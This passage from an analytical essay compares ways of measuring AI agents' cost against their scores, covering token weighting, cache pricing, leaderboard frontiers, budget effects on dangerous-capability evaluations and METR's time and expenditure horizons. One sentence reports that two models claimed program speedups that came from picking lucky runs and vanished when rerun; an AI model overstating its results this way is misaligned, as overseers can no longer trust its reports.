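| All tokens | 2.48 million | 2.81 million | 4.27 million | Opus, Sol, Argon |
| Dollars, without cache discounts | $10.20 | $5.70 | $8.80 | Sol, Argon, Opus |
| Dollars, with cache discounts | $1.56 | $0.62 | $2.45 | Sol, Opus, Argon |
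| Running time | 24.9 hours | 44.4 hours | 64.7 hours | Opus, Sol, Argon |

If the three agents had equal scores, Sol would have the best ratio by output tokens or dollars, and Opus would have the best by total tokens or time. Opus took just over half as long as Sol but cost two and a half times as much.

### Counting tokens

Output tokens were less than 1% of the tokens in these runs, because an agent's history goes back into the model at every step. Counting only output tokens therefore leaves out nearly everything an agent reads, while counting all tokens includes the same text many times. In *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026), a run with a team of coding agents used about 186 million tokens, of which only 13 million were new. Weighted by relative price, the total was between 34 and 42 million.

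*When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent* (2026) shows how such weighting works. It converts every token into a number of fresh input tokens:

cost = fresh input + *r*₁ × cached input + *r*₂ × output

Cached input is text that the provider has recently processed and stored. The ratios *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the prices of cached input and output, each divided by the price of fresh input. A cached token counts as 1/5 of a fresh one for GLM but only 7/220 for DeepSeek. The unit therefore differs between models, and comparing them in dollars also requires each model's price for a fresh token.

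The amount of text in a token varies between models because they use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Nous Research found that open-weight models averaged about 3 to 3.4 characters per token. A tokenizer at the low end produces 13% more tokens for the same text than one at the high end, which lowers accuracy per token by 12% even when the answers are identical.

Nobody outside the company can make this correction for a model with hidden reasoning. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models showed about 0.3 characters per billed token because they display only a summary of their reasoning. Some services also reported more reasoning tokens than total output tokens.

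When logs are incomplete, evaluators have to estimate token counts. *NatureBench* (2026), which tests coding agents against results from published scientific papers, lacked full output token counts for some models that it ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. It estimated them at four characters per token and marked the results with an asterisk. If those models write 3 to 3.4 characters per token, the estimates are 15% to 25% too low.

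### Prices, caches and failed runs

Measuring cost in dollars puts all tokens on one scale, but prices change. OpenAI has cut the price of o3 by 80% since its release, which multiplied its correct answers per dollar by five even though its answers stayed the same. A cost in dollars is hard to interpret without the date of the prices used.

Cache discounts matter most for agents. Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million fresh input tokens and $0.20 per million cached ones. In the *TreasuryQA Bench* runs, 22% of Argon's input tokens were billed at full price, and they made up about three-quarters of its bill. Less than 0.2% of the input for Opus and Sol was billed at full price, although storing text in the cache cost extra. The figures don't show whether the model, the scaffold or the provider caused the difference.

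Benchmarks that run agents without pauses probably also understate what users pay when they take breaks. Providers delete cached text after a while, so a user who returns from a break may pay the full price again. SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington project, estimated that a set of recorded Claude and Codex sessions cost $90,888 at July 2026 prices and would have cost $76,556 if the caches had survived every pause. The difference is an upper bound on the savings.

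Counting the cost of failed runs can also change how systems rank. On the Open Agent Leaderboard, which tests general-purpose agents, failed runs cost 20% to 54% more than successful ones. Suppose two agents each spend $1 per success and $1.54 per failure, but one solves 90% of its tasks and the other 50%. Both cost $1 per solved task if the evaluator ignores failures, but $1.17 and $2.54 respectively if failures are included.

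Price and elapsed time can move in opposite directions even for a single model. SemiAnalysis' *deepseek debrief 128 days later* explains that a provider can process more users' requests together on the same chips, which lowers the cost per token but makes each user wait longer.

### Weighing reading against writing

Elapsed time is hard to reproduce because it depends on the hardware and its load. *Beyond Accuracy: Unveiling Inefficiency Patterns in Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the work from token counts. Its measure, Prefill Token Equivalents (PTE), expresses all the work in a run as a number of input tokens.

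A model processes its input in parallel, and the limit is how fast the chip can calculate. It writes its output one token at a time. For each new token, the chip has to load a stored record of the whole context from memory, so writing gets more expensive as the context grows. When an agent pauses to use a tool, the server may discard that record and have to process the entire context again. PTE adds up both kinds of work over all turns:

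PTE = sum over turns of (context tokens + γ × context tokens × tokens written)

The coefficient γ is the cost of loading one token's record divided by the cost of processing one input token. It depends on the model and the chip, and ranges from 0.00068 for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 0.00625 for Llama-3.1-8B.

For example, if a model with a γ of 0.002 reads a 2,000-token question and writes 500 tokens, the turn's PTE is 2,000 + 0.002 × 2,000 × 500 = 4,000. A tool then returns 8,000 tokens, bringing the context to 10,500, and the model writes another 500. The PTE of this turn is 10,500 + 0.002 × 10,500 × 500 = 21,000, over five times that of the first, though the model wrote the same number of tokens in both.

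Su and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on a busy cluster of eight graphics processors and found that elapsed time had a correlation of 0.93 with PTE and −0.38 with output tokens. This evidence is weaker than it seems because they probably correlated averages for successive steps, and both PTE and elapsed time would naturally rise from step to step as the context grows. They report a sample size of 100, but their p-value of 0.26 for output tokens fits about 11 data points.

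The test on different hardware is more convincing. The ranking of models by PTE barely changed across five types of graphics processor, with rank correlations above 0.95, even though γ varied more than fivefold.

PTE also assumes that the server reprocesses the whole context at every turn. Sol read 96% of its input from the cache on *TreasuryQA Bench*, so PTE would greatly overstate how much input the server processed in those runs. PTE suits systems that lose their caches between turns, and a version for hosted models would need to account for cache hits.

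### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) measured agents' costs alongside their scores in 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each on average. HAL plots accuracy against dollars and, separately, against tokens.

On average, less than a third of the models tested on a benchmark were on its dollar frontier, and the most expensive run was on the frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks.

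| Model | Benchmarks where it was on the dollar frontier |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 of 9 |
| GPT-5 | 4 of 9 |
| o4-mini, low effort | 4 of 9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high effort | 1 of 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1 of 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 of 9 |

The frontiers are short partly because HAL draws them as convex hulls. Each hull starts at zero cost and zero accuracy, so the first system on it has the highest accuracy per dollar. Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 per million input tokens, against $15 for Opus 4.1, so its frequent appearances are due more to its price than its ability.

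Opus 4.1 was on three of the eight token frontiers but only one of the eight dollar frontiers, because it used few tokens but each was very expensive. HAL's paper cites this as a reason not to plan around current prices alone. Someone choosing a system this month will still want the dollar frontier, but a researcher studying whether models are becoming more efficient needs a frontier that price cuts don't affect.

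HAL's most quoted cost comparison comes from Online Mind2Web, which tests how well agents use websites. Browser-Use, a scaffold that controls a web browser, cost $1,577 with Claude Sonnet 4. SeeAct, which works from screenshots, cost $171 with GPT-5. The costs differed ninefold, but accuracy differed by only two percentage points. HAL presents this as an effect of scaffolds, but the two runs also used different models. Claude models did better with Browser-Use and OpenAI's with SeeAct, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the model.

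Comparisons that run the same model in a general-purpose scaffold and a specialized one are cleaner. The general-purpose scaffold cost less in 20 of 24 cases, but the specialized one was more accurate in 9 of 12 runs on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research, and in 11 of 12 on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified.

Spending more did not reliably improve accuracy. Higher reasoning effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons, though accuracy and token use were positively correlated on six of the nine benchmarks. HAL leaves out elapsed time because its agents ran on hundreds of machines at once, and waits caused by providers' rate limits would have distorted the results.

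HAL's website lists each agent's accuracy, the total cost of its benchmark run and whether it is on the frontier, but does not divide accuracy by cost. On its page for OpenAI's open model, *GPT-OSS-120B (August 2025)*, the specialized scaffold scored 11.11% on CORE-Bench Hard for $4.21, and the general-purpose one scored 8.89% for $2.79. That ratio would rank the general-purpose scaffold first, although both solved only about one task in ten.

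### Rebuilding the costs from logs

HAL publishes its logs, so other researchers can check its costs. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, extracted 58,197 records from the logs, each covering one agent's run on one task. They applied a standard set of prices to the fresh input, cache read, cache write and output tokens in each record.

Most of HAL's published costs were right. Across 333 runs, the median ratio of published to rebuilt cost was exactly 1, but a few errors were large. HAL listed one run at $489.29, 11.7 times its rebuilt cost of $41.76, and another at $1,789.67, when its rebuilt cost was $180.13. In both cases, the logs are consistent with counting cached tokens twice. Another 16 runs, all with o3, used the old price list, which made their costs five times what they would be at the newer prices. Those costs were correct when HAL recorded them, but they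 distort comparisons with later runs.

An error of this size can move an agent off a frontier or make a competing agent look better than it is. The rebuilt figures also have gaps, because Srinivasan and Menzies found no usable token records for 42 runs and had to make assumptions about caching in others.

They then asked whether each step up a frontier was a real improvement. The seven benchmarks with complete data had 35 steps between neighboring agents. For 27 of those steps, the data couldn't show that the more expensive agent was more accurate.

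| Benchmark | Tasks | Unresolved steps |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 48 | 3 of 4 |
| USACO (competitive programming) | 307 | 0 of 4 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 65 | 2 of 2 |
| CORE-Bench | 45 | 7 of 8 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 165 | 7 of 9 |
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | 6 of 6 |
| AssistantBench (web tasks) | 33 | 2 of 2 |

The small number of tasks explains much of this. The study uses McNemar's test, which counts only the tasks that one agent solves and the other fails. If the agents are equally good, each of these tasks is like a coin toss. The chance that all *m* tosses favor the same agent is 2 × (1/2)^*m*, which is 6% for five tosses and 3% for six. Even with no losses, the more expensive agent therefore needs at least six wins to pass the usual 5% threshold, which is a lead of 12.5 percentage points on 48 tasks. The study also corrects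 for making many comparisons, which makes the threshold stricter.

The leader on the SWE-bench subset cost $170.78 and scored 14.6 points higher than an agent that cost $34.16. Even that lead was unresolved, because each agent solved some tasks that the other failed. An unresolved difference may still be real and large. Fewer than 5% of the pairs of agents on SWE-bench had differences clearly within ten points.

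A buyer also has to choose without certainty. The best estimate is that the leader solves seven more tasks for an extra $136.62, or about $19.50 per additional task. If a fixed bug is worth $200, buying the more expensive agent is a reasonable gamble, and running both agents on more tasks first would reduce the risk.

### Choosing an agent for less

Evaluators can save money by running agents only on the tasks that best distinguish between them, usually those of medium difficulty. Srinivasan and Menzies found that this can make agents look cheaper than they are. On the SWE-bench subset, tasks that 30% to 70% of agents solved cost an average of $2.59 per run, while harder ones cost $4.38. Estimating an agent's full cost from the medium tasks alone understated it by 20.4%.

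That result assumes the evaluator already knows how hard every task is. A more realistic version, which first ran a few tasks at random to estimate difficulty, understated the cost by only 2.7%. Using a separate random sample of tasks for the cost estimate removed nearly all the error on SWE-bench.

Successive halving was the best method for choosing an agent. It gives every candidate the same small amount to spend, drops the lower-scoring half, and repeats until one is left or the money runs out. Running all 34 agents on all 48 SWE-bench tasks would cost $5,399.89. Successive halving met the study's target after $353.62, or 6.6% of that, while testing every agent on the same random tasks took $755.98.

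The target was lenient. It required choosing, in 80% of cases, an affordable agent whose accuracy the data couldn't distinguish from the best affordable agent's. Choosing the $34.16 agent over the leader counted as a success. On SciCode, any affordable choice counted, because no pair of agents was distinguishable. With a quarter of the full budget, successive halving found the highest-scoring affordable agent on SWE-bench in 60.5% of trials. Its choices averaged only 1.4 points less accurate than the best, which is perhaps the more useful result.

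The study also replayed old results. In the main version, each method could see what a task would cost before paying for it, and successive halving was the cheapest method on six of the seven benchmarks and tied for cheapest on the other. Without that knowledge, it was the cheapest on four.

### What other leaderboards divide

Other public comparisons use several cost figures. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* describes Game Arena, where models play ten games against each other. Arena runs Agent Arena, which measures agents on tasks its users bring. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, publishes a combined Intelligence Index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compares American and Chinese models, most recently in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026).

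| Comparison | Cost figure | What orders the systems |
|---|---|---|
| *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* | Dollars for the whole benchmark | Accuracy |
| Game Arena | Dollars per turn ÷ average dollars per turn in that game | Elo rating |
| Agent Arena | Dollars per task, at a chosen percentile | Net improvement score |
| Open Agent Leaderboard | Total dollars ÷ tasks attempted | Average success rate |
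| Artificial Analysis | Dollars ÷ tasks in each evaluation, then a weighted average | Intelligence Index |
| CAISI | Dollars ÷ tasks that both models solved | Estimated capability |

None of these leaderboards ranks systems by score divided by cost. ARC-AGI-3 calculates its score from a ratio of action counts and reports dollar cost separately.

Game Arena divides a model's cost per turn in each game by the average for all models, then takes the geometric mean of the ten results as the model's cost index. A plain average would mostly reflect the most expensive game, because costs per turn differ by orders of magnitude between games. A model with an index of 2 costs about twice the average. According to the paper, the index depends on which models take part. The averages cancel out when comparing two models that played the same games, so this affects a comparison only when one of the models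 skipped a game, and 11 of the 39 models have no poker results.

Six models are on the frontier, from GPT-6 Luna at 0.13 cents per turn to Gemini 4 Carbon at 27.74 cents. Cost per turn does not account for the extra cost of taking more turns to finish a game.

Agent Arena counts at most the first three tasks in each session, where a task can span several exchanges between the user and the agent. Later tasks cost more because they carry more history, so counting them would make a model look expensive just because people like to keep using it. But the limit understates the cost for people who work in long sessions.

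Readers can view the frontier at the 25th, 50th or 95th percentile of cost per task. The 95th percentile helps readers anticipate very large bills. The median can mislead someone planning a budget, because a few long tasks may account for much of the spending. Srinivasan and Menzies found the same problem when they estimated full benchmark costs from medians.

The Open Agent Leaderboard's launch article lists the top five combinations of scaffold and model over six benchmarks. The last column, cost per success, is calculated from the other two.

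| Scaffold and model | Success rate | Cost per task | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Solo, Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | $8.54 | $11.70 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | $8.03 | $11.99 |
| Smolagent, Claude Opus 4.5 | 66% | $4.39 | $6.65 |
| ReAct with tool shortlisting, Gemini 3 Pro | 62% | $0.66 | $1.06 |
| ReAct with tool shortlisting, Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% | $3.78 | $6.10 |

The fourth-place system would come first by a wide margin if systems were ranked by cost per success. Switching from it to the leader costs about $72 per additional success. The first three rows use the same model, but their costs differ by a factor of two.

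Artificial Analysis calculates the cost of each evaluation from the prices of fresh input, cache reads, cache writes, reasoning and answers. It divides that cost by the number of tasks, then averages the results with the same weights as its index, which currently covers nine evaluations. This arithmetic average gives expensive evaluations more influence than Game Arena's geometric mean would. Suppose model A costs $0.10 per task on one test and $5 on another, while model B costs $0.20 and $4. With equal weights, B is cheaper by the arithmetic average ($2.10 against $2.55), but A is cheaper by the geometric mean ($0.71 against $0.89).

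In *AI Trends*, Artificial Analysis also charts how the cost per task has changed over time for models above fixed levels of capability. Comparing costs at a fixed score avoids the need to decide how much an extra point is worth.

### Government comparisons at matched performance

CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes a similar approach. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that one US model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model at a similar level of performance across 13 benchmarks. The announcement quoted the Secretary of Commerce as saying that "American AI dominates", so a skeptical reader might have questioned the choice of reference model. But in the 2026 evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with differences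 ranging from 53% less to 41% more.

CAISI excluded US models that did significantly worse than DeepSeek's on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. Its estimated capability was close to DeepSeek's, at 749 against 800 on a scale where 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. But excluding models by price per token could remove one that costs less per task because it uses fewer tokens.

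CAISI averaged costs only over the tasks that both models solved, so its figures exclude money spent on failures. It also had to drop PortBench, a software benchmark with partial credit, because CAISI's method requires each task to be either solved or unsolved.

The token prices help explain why neither model was always cheaper.

| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
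| Fresh input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Cached input | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

Without caching, an agent run with a million input tokens and 10,000 output tokens would cost $1.77 with DeepSeek and $0.80 with GPT-5.4 mini. If 95% of the input came from the cache, it would cost $0.14 with DeepSeek and $0.15 with GPT-5.4 mini. With these token counts for both models, DeepSeek is cheaper only when the cache supplies more than about 93% of the input.

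## Budgets and judgments of dangerous capability

Governments and AI companies also run evaluations to find out whether a model could help someone do serious harm, for example by breaking into computer networks. Many companies have policies that call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability. Safety evaluators have to find out what a model could do for someone willing to spend as much as the harm is worth to them, whereas a buyer wants to know what it does at a sensible price.

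Suppose a score of 90% on the invented test marked a dangerous level of ability. Only Large reaches that score, but accuracy per token ranks it last. If the evaluator instead tested only at a small budget, stopping every run at 1,000 tokens, Large would rarely get as far as an answer, and the evaluator would conclude that no system came near 90%. The evaluator also wouldn't learn what Medium could do with 10,000 tokens.

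The budget is part of elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's best performance. If the score is still rising when the tokens run out, the result is a lower bound on what the model can do. High-budget results also give early warning because, as AISI points out, abilities too expensive to use today may become affordable as prices fall. Cottier's *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* describes how testing the newest models gets more expensive while any given level of ability gets cheaper.

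### Success rates and the logarithm of tokens

In its work with Irregular, AISI found that success rates on its hacking tasks rise roughly with the logarithm of the tokens allowed per attempt. Each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points. AISI's example is a model that succeeds in 5% of attempts with 2 million tokens and "might reach 30%" with 50 million. The example is hypothetical, but it is useful for the arithmetic. Going from 2 million to 50 million takes 4.6 doublings, so each adds about 5.4 points:

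success rate ≈ 5% + 5.4 points × log₂(tokens ÷ 2 million)

An evaluator who stopped at 2 million tokens would measure a success rate one-sixth of the rate at 50 million. A limit of 50 million would also be too low to find the model's highest rate, since the formula gives 41% at 200 million. The formula can't hold at every budget, because it gives a negative rate below about a million tokens and eventually exceeds 100%. Where it does hold, successes per token fall as the budget grows. If every attempt uses its whole budget, the model gets 2.5 successes per 100 million tokens at the 2 million limit and 0.6 at the 50 million limit. The smaller limit would therefore score better on an efficiency measure, even though it hides most of the model's ability.

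Even with a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. A full evaluation costs more because it needs many tasks and several runs of each. At $10 a run, five runs of each of 71 tasks would cost $3,550 per model.

The budget also affects estimates of how fast models are improving. Evaluators often summarize a model by its time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds at a set rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. AISI uses a success rate of 80% for its hacking tasks. For the best models in mid-2026, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The trend over the previous year was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit. AISI had earlier estimated that horizons doubled every 4.7 months at the lower limit, and a trend 60% steeper would double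 them every 2.9 months.

According to AISI, longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest ones first. The newest models are the most likely to have solved those tasks without the limit.

### What larger budgets added on seven benchmarks

McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, tested how far this extends beyond hacking. They ran six models on five benchmarks with a single scaffold. The models came out between May 2025 and March 2026, and all are now several releases old. Each model attempted each task ten times, five with feedback on whether its submissions were right and five without. The team also used existing AISI data on two hacking benchmarks, which brought the number of models to 12.

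The limits ranged from 5 million to 30 million tokens per run on the five main benchmarks. When a run's history passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary. Models could submit up to 999 answers, but a run ended if a second model judged that at least three submissions in a row were equivalent.

The team drew a score curve by recording when each run first reached its best score. On a pass-or-fail benchmark, the curve at *t* tokens is the share of runs that had succeeded by then, so one set of long runs also gives results for every smaller budget. This saves a great deal of money, but METR warns that agents may plan differently when they know their token budget. An agent with a limit of 10 million tokens may hurry less in its first million than one that has only a million. The curve may therefore understate scores at small budgets and overstate the gain from a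 larger budget.

The table shows the average gain when the budget is raised from the level published evaluations typically use to the level in the study. Where published budgets vary, the table uses the largest. The last column divides the gain by the number of tenfold increases in budget.

| Benchmark | Typical budget | Budget tested | Gain (points) | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
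| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that the two programming benchmarks have little headroom beyond typical budgets, but the last column suggests otherwise for TerminalBench. The gain is small because the budget rose by only 37%, and at that rate a tenfold increase would add nearly as much as on FrontierMath. The starting budget of 7.3 million tokens also corresponds to the longest time limit on the public leaderboard, 3.3 hours, while the median task gets 15 minutes. AISI's summary starts from 1 million tokens instead and reports gains of about 25% on the programming tests by 10 million.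 Both figures may be right, but the choice of starting budget changes how much headroom the benchmarks appear to have.

The averages are also rough. The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied by more than ten points either way between models, and 11.7 points on 12 FrontierMath problems equals less than one and a half problems.

The team counted a curve as flat if, at the end, it was rising by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens.

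- On TerminalBench and the larger hacking benchmark, every model was still improving at the limit.
- On HealthBench, all six models had flattened within the typical 16,000 tokens.
- On FrontierMath, the two oldest models flattened early, while later ones generally kept improving.
- On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, five of the six models flattened somewhere between the typical budget and the limit.
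- SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern.

The criterion for "still improving" is easy to meet. With 60 runs per model and feedback condition on FrontierMath, one success in the second half of the budget is enough. For a safety evaluator, it is probably better to err toward counting a model as still improving.

### Reach, efficiency and reliability

To explain why newer models had higher curves, McFadyen and colleagues split the improvement into reach, efficiency and reliability. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate runs. Efficiency is the number of output tokens it needs to solve a task within its reach, and reliability is the share of runs in which it solves such a task.

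They estimated how each part changed with a model's release date. The table gives these estimates as the expected change from the oldest model to the newest on a task of average difficulty.

| Benchmark | Reach | Output tokens per solution | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 points | −32% (not significant) | +61 points |
| Hacking tasks | +49 points | −75% | +22 points |
| TerminalBench | +25 points | −33% | +15 points |
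| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | +7% (not significant) | +22 points |
| HealthBench | +10 points | −49% | +1 point (not significant) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +3.5 points | −19% | +10 points |

The paper attributes the progress mainly to reach and reliability. That is fair for FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, but efficiency also improved substantially on the hacking tasks, where the newest model needed a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest. Output tokens are also a small part of what an agent uses, so the efficiency column may not match the change in cost.

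A ratio of score to cost responds mainly to efficiency. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, uses a million tokens on each and solves 50, for a ratio of 0.5 successes per million tokens. One successor solves the same 50 tasks with half the tokens on every attempt, so its ratio doubles to 1. A second successor solves those 50 tasks with as many tokens as the original agent, but it uses 20 million tokens on each of the other 50 and solves 20 of them. It uses 1,050 million tokens for 70 successes, so its ratio falls to 0.067.

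The second successor can do things that no earlier agent could, yet its ratio is less than a seventh of the old agent's. A comparison limited to tasks that both agents solved, such as CAISI's, would show no difference between them. Ratios reflect reliability to a limited extent, since failed runs use tokens. If an agent goes from solving a task half the time to solving it every time, and its runs use the same number of tokens, its successes per token only double.

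### Metrics from a score curve

Each metric in METR's review makes an assumption about the agent or its score curve.

| Metric | What it reports | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Score at fixed spending | The score each agent gets with the same budget | More spending would change little |
| Score at the plateau | The score once extra spending stops helping | The curve flattens somewhere |
| Spending at fixed score | The least an agent must spend to reach a target | The agent can reach the target at all |
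| Returns to spending | The gain from each doubling or percentage increase in spending | The gains follow a regular pattern |
| Time horizon | The length of task, in human time, that the agent solves half the time | Human time is a good guide to difficulty, and the agent had enough budget |
| Expenditure horizon | The largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as people | The agent's returns diminish faster than people's |

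AISI's hypothetical model shows how the first four measures relate. It scores 5% with 2 million tokens, needs 50 million tokens to score 30%, and gains 5.4 points each time the token budget doubles. It has no plateau score because its curve hasn't flattened.

The usual way to show that AI is getting cheaper is to measure the spending needed to reach a fixed score. That measure would be enough to describe progress if each new model only did what the old one did for, say, a third of the price. METR doubts that this is the case, because new models seem to reach scores that earlier ones would hardly have reached at any price. McFadyen and colleagues call this "reach".

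The time horizon is also limited by its tasks, most of which are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says these tasks are much cleaner than most paid work.

The expenditure horizon, which METR introduced in July 2026, is meant for problems where the score can keep improving, such as making a program faster. Suppose people improve a program by 1% for every $100 spent. An agent improves it by 10% for $200, 15% for $800 and 20% for $2,000, with no further improvement after that. People would also get 20% for $2,000, so the agent's expenditure horizon is $2,000. The agent saves at most $800, though, by doing for $200 what would cost $1,000 in human labor. Beyond that point, further improvements are cheaper to get from people.

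The metric is relevant to dangerous capability because several AI companies' safety policies treat the ability to automate AI research as a threshold. METR applied it to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on fixed hardware. Since 2024, contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

METR first estimated the cost of human progress. Two leading contestants described the time they had spent on six records, and METR also had a model estimate the hours each accepted change took. It settled on about 16 hours of work per 1% improvement in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Then it gave agents the March 2026 record as a starting point and up to $10,000 each for tokens and computing time. Experiments took 70% to 90% of the money in most runs.

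GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The speedups they reported came from selecting lucky runs and disappeared when METR reran their programs. Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, $3,300, which corresponds to a speedup of about 1.5%. GPT-5.5 reached $2,300, a speedup of about 1%. METR puts the total human effort on the contest at about $250,000. It hasn't reported horizons for the stronger models released since.

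The result depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumption changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120 and reverses the order of the two models. The highest figure also exceeds the $10,000 limit on a run, so METR presumably assumed that the agent would keep its lead without further gains. METR says the metric is still a principled way to reduce a curve to one number, and that the models' order is roughly preserved. Two models and three assumptions are weak evidence that the order is preserved. The metric will also stop working once agents beat people at every budget, because the curves will no longer cross.

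### Are longer time horizons bought with more spending?

METR's best-known finding is that time horizons have grown exponentially for years. If developers achieved this by spending ever more on each task, the trend would show what is possible at great expense but would be a poor guide to what is practical. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that there is moderate evidence that spending has risen in this way.

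Ord used a METR chart that shows how each model's 50% time horizon grows with the money allowed per task. He divided the money by the horizon to get an hourly cost, then looked for each curve's "sweet spot", where the hourly cost is lowest, and its saturation point, where a 10% increase in spending adds only 1% to the horizon. At their sweet spots, the models cost from 40 cents an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to $40 (o3), compared with $120 for a human engineer. Hourly costs rose further along the curves, to $13 for Grok 4 at the start of its plateau, $120 for GPT-5 at a two-hour horizon, and $350 for o3 at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs at both points.

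The sweet spot is the point where horizon per dollar is highest, so diminishing returns set in before it, rather than exactly at it as Ord says. The same is true of the point where accuracy per token is highest.

Ord lists several weaknesses in his analysis. The chart had few models, some curves jumped at the end because models held back their answers, and METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models from those of o1, an expensive model. Two of the three models with the highest hourly costs, o3 and GPT-5, had prices estimated this way.

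Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, argues that rising cost per task doesn't show that models are becoming less competitive. A task that takes a person ten hours costs more than one that takes an hour, whether a person or a model does it. The relevant measure is the model's cost as a share of what a person would charge. Greenblatt's charts use made-up data to illustrate the argument, so they don't show whether that share has risen.

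Another reply to Ord used METR's published data on individual runs to measure model costs as a share of human costs. For recent models, successful runs on tasks near each model's 50% horizon cost roughly 3% as much as human work, with no upward trend. Limiting spending to a fraction of the human cost also barely slowed progress, with the horizon doubling every 3.0 to 3.3 months whether the limit was 1/32 of the human cost or there was no limit.

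The reply also explains why Ord's figures are much higher. GPT-5 solved tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but under Ord's method it reaches a horizon of that length only with a limit of over $10 per task. The larger limit also lets GPT-5 solve some tasks several times longer, which raises its estimated horizon. Ord then divides the whole limit by the horizon, although tasks of that length cost far less. According to the reply, this overstates the cost by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model.

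The reply's figures are biased in the other direction because they cover only successful runs, and models probably succeed on the cheaper tasks of any given length. Including failures raised the costs of several reasoning models. Even so, I think a share near 3% leaves a lot of room for retries, and that the reply is more convincing about what users pay. Ord's figure is closer to what an evaluator needs, which is how high to set the spending limit per task to see a model's full horizon.

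AISI's data on tokens and task length give conflicting evidence on the same question. AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task with the time a person would take, on 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks. It reports a power law with an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0. At that rate, tokens per human hour stay level or fall as tasks get longer, which supports Greenblatt's view. But AISI also says that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions. Going from a minute to an hour would then multiply the tokens by about a thousand, while an exponent of 1 implies a factor of only 60. On those figures, long tasks get much more expensive per human hour, as Ord fears. AISI has not yet published the full analysis.

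### When small budgets are the right test

Some people who might misuse a model have little money, so its performance on a small budget indicates how many people could use it to do harm. McFadyen and colleagues say this is why the low-budget end of the curve matters. A model that reaches a dangerous success rate for $1 is a different problem from one that needs $10,000, even if both end up at the same score. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord's report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), makes a related point about models whose weights anyone can download or steal. If performance depends heavily on inference compute, it matters less who has the weights and more who can pay for the compute.

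Spending more on inference can't fully make up for a weaker model. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that models trained with more compute score higher at any inference budget. It estimates that offsetting a tenfold cut in training compute takes about 25 times as much inference compute, and that the gains from inference eventually flatten out.

Companies deciding whether to deploy a model for ordinary work also have good reason to care about small budgets. A firm that will spend at most 50 cents per customer request learns little from a score measured with a budget of 50 million tokens. It makes sense for the firm to compare models at the budget it will use, or by net value.

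A small budget is also enough where the curve is flat, as on HealthBench. Without feedback, no model used up its budget there, because each run ended when the model kept submitting equivalent answers. But a flat curve for one long run doesn't rule out gains from using the tokens differently. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the same 10 million tokens among ten runs and counted a success if any of them passed, the share of HealthBench tasks solved rose from 50% to 78%. Here a pass meant scoring above the median, and a user would still have to pick out the good answer.

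## What an evaluation report should disclose

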